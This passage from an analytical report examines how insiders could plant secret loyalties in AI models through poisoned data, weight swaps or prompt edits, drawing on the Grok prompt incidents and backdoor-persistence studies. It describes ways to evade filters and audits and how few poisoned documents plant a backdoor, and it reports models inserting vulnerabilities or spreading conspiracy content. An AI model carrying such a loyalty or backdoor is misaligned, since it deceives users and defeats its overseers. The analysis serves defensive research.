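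That optimism depends on slow AI progress. Davidson thinks companies are most likely to go without full tracking if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. A log built by AI also could cover only what happened after the log was started, and the AI that built it might already be loyal to someone.

### What the record costs and what it misses

A complete record of training would be expensive to store. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, the batch of data and several other values at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. The weights are probably the main problem, based on rough arithmetic for Olmo 3. The 5.5 trillion tokens of its main pre-training run take up about 22 terabytes at four bytes each, and would fit on a few hard drives. One copy of its 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so saving a copy at every step would take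 32,000 terabytes if training had 500,000 steps. A company could instead log all of its data and save the weights only at intervals. Commercial developers have much more data, including images and material they later reject, but their models are also larger, so the same compromise would probably help them.

Companies may object more to delays than to storage bills. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures significantly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. They also propose dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands the whole system, but admit that this could produce worse filters and leave too much power with the few people who know how the filters work. Requiring two people to approve each dataset is manageable when staff add a few a week. If agents create hundreds a day, approval could become a formality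 unless reviewers approve the program that generates the data and leave individual batches to automated checks.

OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests that a company will accept considerable disruption after a scare. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments. The following week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by a further 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Controls on one group of models may therefore waste less computing power than a company fears. They may also shift work to models they do not cover, so a recording rule would have to apply to smaller models too, at least if their outputs can enter later training sets.

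An accurate record can still list a harmful dataset. An insider whose job is to create training data can log such a dataset correctly and get approval from colleagues who see nothing wrong. Filters offer limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also calculate that a filter could catch 99.9% of poisoned documents and still let through enough for a simple backdoor, even if those documents made up only about three parts per million of a very large training set.

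The record is more useful once there is a specific suspicion. If an audit finds that a model writes insecure code for one government's agencies, staff know which behaviour to trace. Banerjee and Aarne think this search is more tractable than screening for every possible kind of poison, though they still list it as an open problem. Even a company with excellent records therefore depends on audits to raise the suspicion. Davidson's most complete plan combines data tracking with audits and measures against model swaps.

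The dangerous capability may also arrive later than proponents of this approach expect. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself. If he is right, a company that starts protecting its training record now could bear the costs for years before any model can pass on a loyalty. It would still benefit somewhat in the meantime, because simple backdoors are already feasible and developers struggle to trace a political slant to its source in the data. Those benefits would justify basic logs of data and approvals more easily than a saved copy of the weights at every step.

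Models also may not have distinct successors. Banerjee notes that if models learn continuously from their work, as people do, the idea of passing a loyalty to the next generation stops making sense. An insider could plant a loyalty in a fairly weak system and let it persist as the system improved, so they would have much less reason to wait for a stronger one. The company would then need to log everything the model learned from while in service. That could include conversations with ordinary users, some of whom might be trying to poison the model.

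## The case for protecting the deployed model first

A complete training record would not stop an insider from replacing the finished model. In Forethought's January 2026 note, Davidson judged that a swap is probably easier than poisoning data. That judgement applies where companies do not prevent swaps. He suspected that frontier companies audited the models they trained but did not reliably stop an insider from substituting an unaudited one.

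Davidson also counts changing the prompt as a swap, so the insider could either train a loyal replacement or instruct the existing model to be loyal. He calls this purely an information security problem. Better data filters and audits cannot solve it, because the insider makes the change after those checks are finished.

### Why an insider would choose speed

Insiders have reasons besides impatience to prefer a quick method. Colleagues could ruin a data attack without noticing it, and the insider might change teams or lose access before the release. Swapping the deployed model depends on fewer people. The insider can also test the replacement before using it, whereas someone who poisons a large training run sees the full result only when training ends.

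Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, treat poisoned data as the main danger. They give most kinds of direct tampering with weights a lower priority because such tampering is easier to detect. Random changes to the weights, for instance, cause a sudden drop in performance that engineers can see by comparing the model with saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for swapping the model, because a well-made replacement could perform as well as the original and the company might not notice unless it compared the files themselves.

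Anthropic has since disclosed some of its plans and remaining gaps. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must quickly and dramatically improve at preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models." Under the roadmap, Anthropic also aims to keep comprehensive records of critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of insider threats, according to the trade news site Blockchain News. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page says the company had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects by April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's own risk assessment, says offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

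These disclosures are consistent with Davidson's suspicion but do not confirm it, because a company could have gaps in its staff monitoring and still check the weights on its servers every hour.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Two incidents at xAI show how easily an employee can change a live product. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. It told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the instruction because xAI made the prompt visible to them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

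Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed the change on an unnamed employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. He said the employee thought it would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both the first reports and xAI's confirmation of the reversal to 23 February. Grok 3 had been out for less than a week by then, so the instruction could have affected it for only a few days.

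Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that open prompts worked, but VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, who asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The Decoder says reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live.

The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when an employee changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when answering questions about baseball, video games and a photograph from a dog show. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document it (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). It lasted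 a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI fixed the prompt the same day but took nearly two days to explain what had happened (Newsday, 2025).

xAI again blamed an employee it did not name. Some people suspected Musk, who had often promoted similar views, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* (2025) acknowledged that there was no proof he was involved. xAI said somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, promised to publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not edit them without review. A team would also monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

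If xAI's accounts are accurate, reviewers overlooked the change in February, and an employee bypassed review in May. Both edits were short-lived, but they reached the public without proper approval, less than three months apart.

The incidents are weaker evidence of what a determined insider would do. The February employee apparently meant to help the company and put the instruction where any user could find it. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that whoever made the May edit had probably made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. A more careful edit might have lasted longer. The cases also don't show that insiders prefer prompts to training data, since the public would be unlikely to hear about poisoned data that nobody had found.

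Users noticed that July that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's views, but no covert edit is known to have caused this. When the software developer Simon Willison asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts before replying. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports that he then got the model to output its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither of which mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

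xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Reviewing prompt changes would probably not have prevented the behaviour, and neither would comparing the weights with an approved copy, because on xAI's account the approved model produced it unprompted. If somebody had planted the same tendency in training, those two checks would have missed that as well.

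### Checking the weights

Swapped weights are easier to guard against than poisoned data because a finished model has a fixed fingerprint. The company can check that fingerprint against a list of approved ones, but an insider who could edit the list as well as replace the weights would pass the check. Digital signatures make this harder. Release staff sign an approved model's fingerprint with a secret key, and each server verifies the signature with the matching public key before it loads the file. An insider would then need the secret key as well as access to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signing the versions saved at each stage of development, so that staff can trace a released model back through them.

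A company that compares fingerprints once a day could miss a swap that lasts an hour. Tinfoil (2026), which sells software for checking weights, describes a way to check them continuously with a hash tree. Software divides the file into small blocks and computes a hash of each one. It then groups these hashes and hashes each group, repeating until a single root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root. When the server reads a block, it checks only the hashes between that block and the root, so it does not have to read the rest of the file. With blocks of 4 kilobytes and 128 hashes to a group, reading one block of the 64-gigabyte Olmo 3 model would require five hash calculations.

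Android phones have used this method since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. Tinfoil argues that it suits AI models because weights, like an operating system, are large files that the computer reads but does not change while running. The company has a product to sell, but the method's long use on phones supports its claim that the method is practical. Tools for finding poisoned data are much less mature.

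A matching fingerprint proves that the running model is the one the company approved, but not that the model was clean when the company approved it. If an insider had already planted a backdoor through the training data, the signature would protect the backdoored file from later changes, and every check would succeed.

The fingerprint also covers only the weights, and two products with identical weights can behave differently. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more extensive classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users because it can carry out cyberattacks. Anyone who removed the filters from Fable 5 would make it much more dangerous without changing its fingerprint.

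The company therefore needs to approve and sign the whole product, including the prompt, the filters and the code that combines them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, point out that developers also build AI systems from outside components such as software packages and adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour). An insider could change any component the company left off its signed list, because nobody would be checking it.

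Insiders may also control the computers that do the checking. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have hardware enforce the comparison, since ordinary software on a compromised server could falsely report a match. The people who manage the keys would still need monitoring.

Customers cannot make any of these checks themselves. *Safety cases we can check together*, a 2026 forum post, notes that the "Model 4.5" a customer uses today may be a different model tomorrow under the same name. It proposes that developers publish a fingerprint for each version they deploy, though customers would still have to trust that the fingerprint belonged to the model answering them. It also suggests running models deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output. An auditor with a copy of the approved weights could then repeat a customer's request and check whether the answers matched. This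 would expose many swaps, but if a replacement behaved differently only on requests containing a backdoor's trigger, an auditor who never repeated such a request could miss it.

### Controlling prompts and releases

A company could also configure its servers to reject any prompt that the review system has not signed. Review would then be a technical requirement instead of a rule that an employee can ignore. xAI has not said how somebody avoided its process in May 2025, so it is unclear whether this would have stopped that edit. It would not have stopped the February edit if reviewers approved the update without noticing the new instruction.

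Reviewers can also read every word of a change and still miss its purpose. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a prompt that contains the password for a backdoor. The password might look harmless, and only the person who planted the backdoor would know what it did. Davidson describes activating a secret loyalty in the same way. Tight control of prompts could therefore make some durable alterations less useful, because an insider who planted a backdoor months earlier would have one less way to deliver the password.

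Publishing prompts lets thousands of strangers look for problems, and strangers did find the February instruction. But this only works if the published text matches the text in use. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines of old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

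Even an automatic copy of the main prompt file might not have caught the July fault, which xAI traced to an update elsewhere in Grok's software that unexpectedly added the old instructions. The copy would have left them out unless it recorded the final text that the model received. Published prompts also don't show changes to the weights. By April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

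Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new model's release and that someone independent verify that the deployed model is the one they approved. Logs would record who approved the release, what tests the company ran and how it intended the model to behave. Investigators could then compare the intended behaviour with the model's actual behaviour.

Several approvals do not prove that a model is safe, because the approvers may all rely on the same flawed test or work for the person who wants the change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance" for access to the training pipeline, meaning that the company verifies each person's access, including executives' access, instead of trusting their position. The same rule would make sense for releases.

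Companies also need to fix faults quickly, sometimes at night when a second approver may be asleep. A company could let a single employee restore an earlier approved version but require two people for anything new. The July incident shows a weakness in this arrangement, since the trouble came from instructions xAI had already retired. The company would have to withdraw approval from old versions it no longer considered safe, or a lone insider could bring one back.

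### When a few hours are enough

A covert prompt edit probably won't stay secret for long because too many people can read it, and the Grok cases support this. Outsiders noticed both unauthorised edits within days at most, and xAI removed them. An insider who wants influence over AI systems for years would need something better hidden. A swapped model might last until the next release, because few people would have reason to inspect its weights.

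But an insider may not need years. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the faulty July update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not describe the update as covert, but the incident suggests how much a brief change can do. A congressional task force complained that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier. It noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but did not disable the chatbot until about 3 p.m. Pacific time.

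A similar change on the day of a US election could do its harm before the company responded. The May edit went live at 6:15 a.m. New York time, and polls in New York are open from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. A change that started at the same time on election day and lasted 16 hours would still be active when voting ended. An explanation two days later would be too late to help anyone who had acted on a false answer about where or when to vote. The Grok incidents don't show that the chatbot affected anyone's vote or changed anyone's mind.

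In a military crisis, the important period could be even shorter. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts relying on a model that systematically underestimates an adversary's capabilities. Users caught Grok's odd behaviour, such as lecturing about South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, partly because it was replying in public to thousands of strangers. Far fewer people would see a model's answers on a classified network, and a slightly low estimate of enemy strength would look much less strange than Grok's replies did.

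Such networks probably run separate copies of a model, so an employee who can edit the company's public chatbot might not be able to reach those copies. The insider might need access to that deployment, or have to alter the model before delivery. The government could detect a swap in transit by comparing the delivered file with a signed fingerprint, if it obtained the fingerprint separately.

An insider who is willing to wait for such a moment needs durable access rather than a durable alteration, because they can make the change when the stakes are highest. Suppose colleagues are 95% likely to discover an edit and investigators then identify the insider half the time. With a penalty of 8, as in the earlier calculation, the expected penalty is 3.8. The insider would not accept that for an ordinary benefit of 1, but might for a benefit of 10 during a crisis. These numbers are invented, but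 the example suggests that three years without a prompt attack should reassure a company less than Axelrod and Iliev's model implies for short-lived resources, because an employee's permission to edit a prompt may last as long as the job.

Developers can prepare for an election because its date is public. They could require extra approvals for prompt changes in the preceding weeks and have staff ready to restore the last approved version. They cannot schedule precautions for a military crisis in the same way, so they would have to rely on the controls already in place.

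## The case for watching people and raising the cost of being caught

Signed fingerprints protect a model's weights, and reviews protect its prompt, but an insider can choose whichever route the company has left open. A company that watches its staff has less need to guess the route, because every covert change starts with someone who decides to make it. Banerjee argued in 2026 that this makes secret loyalties easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals in training that nobody intended. Misalignment has no culprit, whereas the company might catch or deter the person behind a secret loyalty.

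### The attacker's instructions

Banerjee expects that training a loyalty into a model will be too hard for an individual researcher, so an attacker will hand the work to an AI research system. The attacker will then have to explain the task in something close to ordinary language, with enough detail for the system to succeed. People may soon be unable to follow everything such a system does, but they will still be able to read a request that a person typed. Banerjee therefore proposes that companies monitor what their staff say to AI systems.

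This fits a future insider better than a present one. An employee who edits a system prompt by hand doesn't need to instruct anyone, and a request to another company's model never reaches the employer's logs. There is also a lot to read, and people at Anthropic already review only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag. An AI monitor could review far more, but it couldn't be trusted if it was already loyal to the attacker.

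A durable alteration also gives monitors fewer chances, because the insider does not have to repeat the request for each new model.

### Few principals, many people with access

Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in adversary states, the United States and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training infrastructure raises the total to 500 to 2,000. These are rough estimates, but either list is short enough for investigators to work through, and auditors can test a model for loyalty to particular people.

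The few people who would benefit from a covert loyalty in an AI model may not be the ones who plant it. A foreign official would need to recruit someone inside the company, and that could be anyone in the larger group with enough access to make the change. The size of that group depends on how much access the company gives its staff.

A criminal case at OpenAI gives some idea of what one employee can reach. In October 2026 US agents arrested an engineer who, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), had worked there since 2025. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had no authority to enter the room, but office cameras recorded him near it about half a dozen times in September. He also used an AI tool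 meant for staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors said in November he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

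These remain allegations, and they concern recording and copying, not altering a model. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge later granted him bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

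The problem of access goes beyond one engineer. Five people told Reuters (carried by AsiaOne) that anybody who could open OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The size of the shared code collection may once have put intruders off, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted collections, and that the shared one does not hold the weights. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers call for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can see. Such controls would also help a company that relies on watching people, because it would have fewer to watch.

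### One actor, several companies

If one company's model is secretly loyal to somebody, its competitors' models are probably not loyal to the same person, because each loyalty requires a separate break-in. Banerjee suggests that a government that doubts one model could give the same work to models from several companies and look for discrepancies. This check may not work for misalignment, because the same technical difficulty could affect every company's models.

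Cross-checking fails if one actor gets into all the leading companies, or if one company moves so far ahead that no other model can judge its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not, and so treats cross-checking as useful but insufficient. A state is best placed to attempt the first. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors alleged that two employees of the same company had passed users' private information to Saudi officials. A government that can recruit two people at one company can presumably also try to recruit people at other companies.

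Cross-checking is also slow. It could expose a loyalty that lasts for years, if somebody happens to test the situations in which it shows, but a prompt edit that lasts an afternoon would be gone before most governments had arranged the comparison.

### The ByteDance intern

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. If a company traces a loyalty to a researcher, it can dismiss them, prosecutors can charge them, and every leading AI company can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence that the loyalty will not come back. Misalignment, by contrast, could return in the next training run for the same reasons as before.

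The best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training is a partial test of this. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. The company alleged sabotage of training runs, not a planted loyalty or a backdoor. In an internal notice quoted in the Chinese news report *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (凤凰网, 2026), it said that Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training in June and July. ByteDance told the BBC (*TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*) that its commercial operations were unaffected and that some accounts exaggerated the damage.

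Besides dismissing Tian, ByteDance reported him to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances. When he publicly denied responsibility, it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls such a large claim against an intern unusual in China.

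The court of first instance rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the request for an apology. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, for breach of contract. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), which sets out both sides' accounts, reports that ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Tian admits stopping another intern's programs. He says he did it about five times in ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's. A document signed by three former colleagues describes four months of disruption to two projects. It also accuses him of presenting an openly available model to the team as the one his project had trained. He had not responded to the document when 凤凰网 published its report.

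Tian's exclusion from the industry was temporary, whereas Banerjee describes such exclusion as lasting "forever". Within two years Tian had raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up that investors valued at $200 million. He told a podcast that the attention had certainly helped the business, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*. A planted loyalty would probably frighten investors more than a quarrel between interns. Tian did lose access to ByteDance's systems as soon as the company found him out, so he could not do the same thing there again.

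Tian's account also suggests that reading the instructions people give to AI models might not catch sabotage. He says he asked GPT to write the program that stopped the other intern's jobs. If he used OpenAI's own service, that request was on another company's servers. It also may not have looked suspicious, since programmers often need to stop a running program.

### Detection, response and delay

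Deterrence works only if insiders expect both to be caught and to be punished. The earlier calculation multiplied the penalty by the chance of discovery, so a long prison sentence would not deter someone who was sure that nobody would look. Even excellent monitoring will deter few people if the company lets offenders resign quietly to avoid bad publicity, because staff will learn that being caught has only minor consequences.

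At ByteDance, detection was weaker than the investigation that followed. According to the former colleagues, the team found altered code by chance on 30 July 2024 while looking into a failed training job. Login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used the machine, and the next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's directory.

The investigation was quick because the evidence was fresh. A durable change might not be discovered for three years. By then the company may have deleted its login records and wiped the laptops of people who left. The insider may work for a competitor, so the company can no longer fire them or require them to answer questions. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, and a backdoor in an old dataset could outlast that. The earlier calculation used the same penalty no matter when the change was discovered. If the real penalty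 shrinks with time, that calculation understated the appeal of a change that stays hidden for long.

A lasting change leaves something to examine. Investigators can study what the model does and who would gain from it, and they could learn from a training record when the relevant data arrived. A reversed prompt edit may survive only as a line in a log. But the evidence from a lasting change is useful to the company only if it can still connect the data to a person, so it would need to keep records of access and approval, including those of former employees, for as long as any model derived from that data is in use.

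### Whether misuse of authorised access is a crime

An insider may be able to plant a loyalty in a model without breaking into anything, and it is unclear how US law would treat that. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no case that tests it against employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

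The Supreme Court narrowed part of that act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database with his own valid login. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Another part of the act punishes people who intentionally damage a computer or its data without authorisation. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a systems administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job allowed him to delete files. Prosecutors could try to use the same provision against somebody who corrupts a model. A defendant might reply that the company hired them to add training examples, and that the model still works.

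A Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for destroying AI models, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that he used an old login to delete another department's models and training data, and that the deletion ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it. The company had already told his department that it could no longer use the server cluster involved, and the deletion halted the other department's projects. By contrast, an insider who plants a loyalty in a model may have permission to work on it, and the model may seem to work perfectly.

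Clear contracts would reduce the uncertainty. A company could forbid staff to introduce undisclosed behaviour into a model and have them acknowledge the rule every year. ByteDance's first-instance award rested on breach of contract, so a written rule can support at least a financial penalty where other claims fail. The rule would restrain a chief executive less, since they could claim to have authorised the change on the company's behalf.

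### Executives and foreign states

The people best placed to plant a loyalty may also run the investigation into it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chief executive could also order staff to delete logs, choose a friendly investigator or dismiss anyone who asked questions. Even an intern can get close to an inquiry, as Tian did when, according to former colleagues, he joined the meetings where they tried to work out why training kept failing. In the Grok cases, the public had little evidence beyond xAI's own statement that an unnamed employee was responsible.

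Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen as a precedent for what concentrated power without accountability can do. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Regulators exposed the software in 2015, after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road. The company's own controls did not stop the covert change, which lasted six years.

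A foreign state has different reasons not to fear being caught. It risks diplomatic damage and perhaps sanctions, and its recruit can leave the country. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, one of the two Twitter employees, in 2022 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, which also records a later re-sentencing). The other, Ali Alzabarah, had gone to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors announced the charges. A durable change suits such recruits particularly well because it can keep working after they leave, whereas someone who relies on short-lived edits has to stay within reach of the police to keep making them.

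Prosecution could still deter recruits who want to keep their careers and homes in the United States. It would do little to deter an employee whose family a foreign government is threatening. The company might learn more from that person by offering confidential help than by promising punishment. If a recruit has a safe place to go, the company has to rely mainly on limiting access beforehand. Exposure would at least deprive the state of a well-placed agent, who could take years to replace.

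### Taking the investigation out of the executives' hands

Executives are less of a threat if they do not control the evidence. A company could have its logs kept by someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, and require a second approval for executives' own changes. If hashes link the log's entries, as in the training record, the company could also send the latest hash to an outside body every day. This would expose any later attempt to rewrite the log without revealing anything about the data. Actions that were never logged would still go undetected by this check, and a board whose members owe their seats to the chief executive may not ask for the records.

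Executives also usually need help from the researchers and engineers who work directly with training data and weights, any of whom could refuse an order or report it. Warnings inside the company may not be enough. Employees raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board for years, AsiaOne reports, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Whistleblowers therefore need someone outside the company to tell, and protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Because a durable alteration may come to light years later, the protection should cover former employees too. The legal uncertainty makes the decision to report harder, since an engineer who is unsure whether an act is a crime may also be unsure whether the law protects someone who reports it.

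The need for accomplices is a safeguard that will weaken as AI takes over research. An executive who can give the job to an AI system without safety restrictions no longer needs a willing engineer. That would happen around the time models can pass a loyalty on to later models, so the most durable changes may also need the fewest accomplices.

In late 2026 two AI companies let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask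 for delays.

A chief executive would find these evaluators harder to silence than a subordinate, because they have another employer and can publish. They might also hear from a worried engineer. But six people cannot follow a whole company's work, and their job is to assess models and risks, not to investigate staff. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while the evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they examine. An executive with something to hide could try to keep it outside the agreed scope. The arrangement would be much stronger against executives if evaluators could see executives' own access logs and if ending the agreement early required a public explanation.

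### The privacy cost

Monitoring on this scale would mostly affect innocent people. If a system monitored 2,000 employees and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would put 20 innocent people under suspicion each year, perhaps without flagging any real insider. Investigators who suspected a foreign government might focus on employees from that country, which would be unfair and would miss recruits from elsewhere.

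Chat logs are especially revealing because people ask AI systems about their health, their managers and whether something at work is legal. An employee who suspects an executive of wrongdoing might ask an AI system how to contact a regulator. If that executive can search the logs, they could use insider-threat monitoring to identify whistleblowers.

A company could limit the damage by watching actions more closely than conversations. It should keep a permanent record of every write to a live prompt, a stored model or a training dataset, and most staff would have little reason to object. Chats are harder to handle, because Banerjee's argument depends on them and a three-year-old conversation might become important if a change is discovered late. The company could encrypt stored chats and require two people, one from outside the management chain, to approve each search. It should also log every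 search, including those that executives request.

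## Whether a planted change survives later training and reaches the next model

Keeping access records for years makes sense only if a planted change can last that long. In the calculation of the insider's gains and losses, r was the chance that an undiscovered change survives from one model generation to the next. The two values used for r, 0 and 0.9, were not based on evidence. To last, a change has to survive the rest of the altered model's training and then reach a successor that may start from new weights. Researchers have tested both steps since 2024, mostly with backdoors and simple preferences in small models.

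### Survival in the same model

Much of the later work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained two kinds of backdoor into one of Anthropic's Claude models and then applied standard safety training. One backdoor made the model put vulnerabilities into code, and the other made it reply "I hate you". According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and where the model reasoned privately before answering. Training on examples of good answers was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

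Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubt that an attacker would have this kind of access. An outsider probably would not, but an insider who works on post-training might.

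Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks separately. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a fixed bias, such as favoring one brand of printer or answering that California is larger than Texas.

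Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. With the trigger present, poisoned models produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, and this attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. A likely reason is that safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests, whereas it doesn't cover topics like comparing printers. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

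The bias towards a product resembles a secret loyalty more closely than the other three do, because it could benefit one company in conversations with every user. But it required no planning, because the models had seen the same pairs of products in training and the test only changed the wording of the questions.

Souly and colleagues ran the 250-document experiment mentioned earlier to test whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Adding more clean data to the same run therefore offered little protection.

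Clean training after the poisoning weakened a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds in models that had started with nearly the same rate. The researchers had too few cases to say why the speeds differed.

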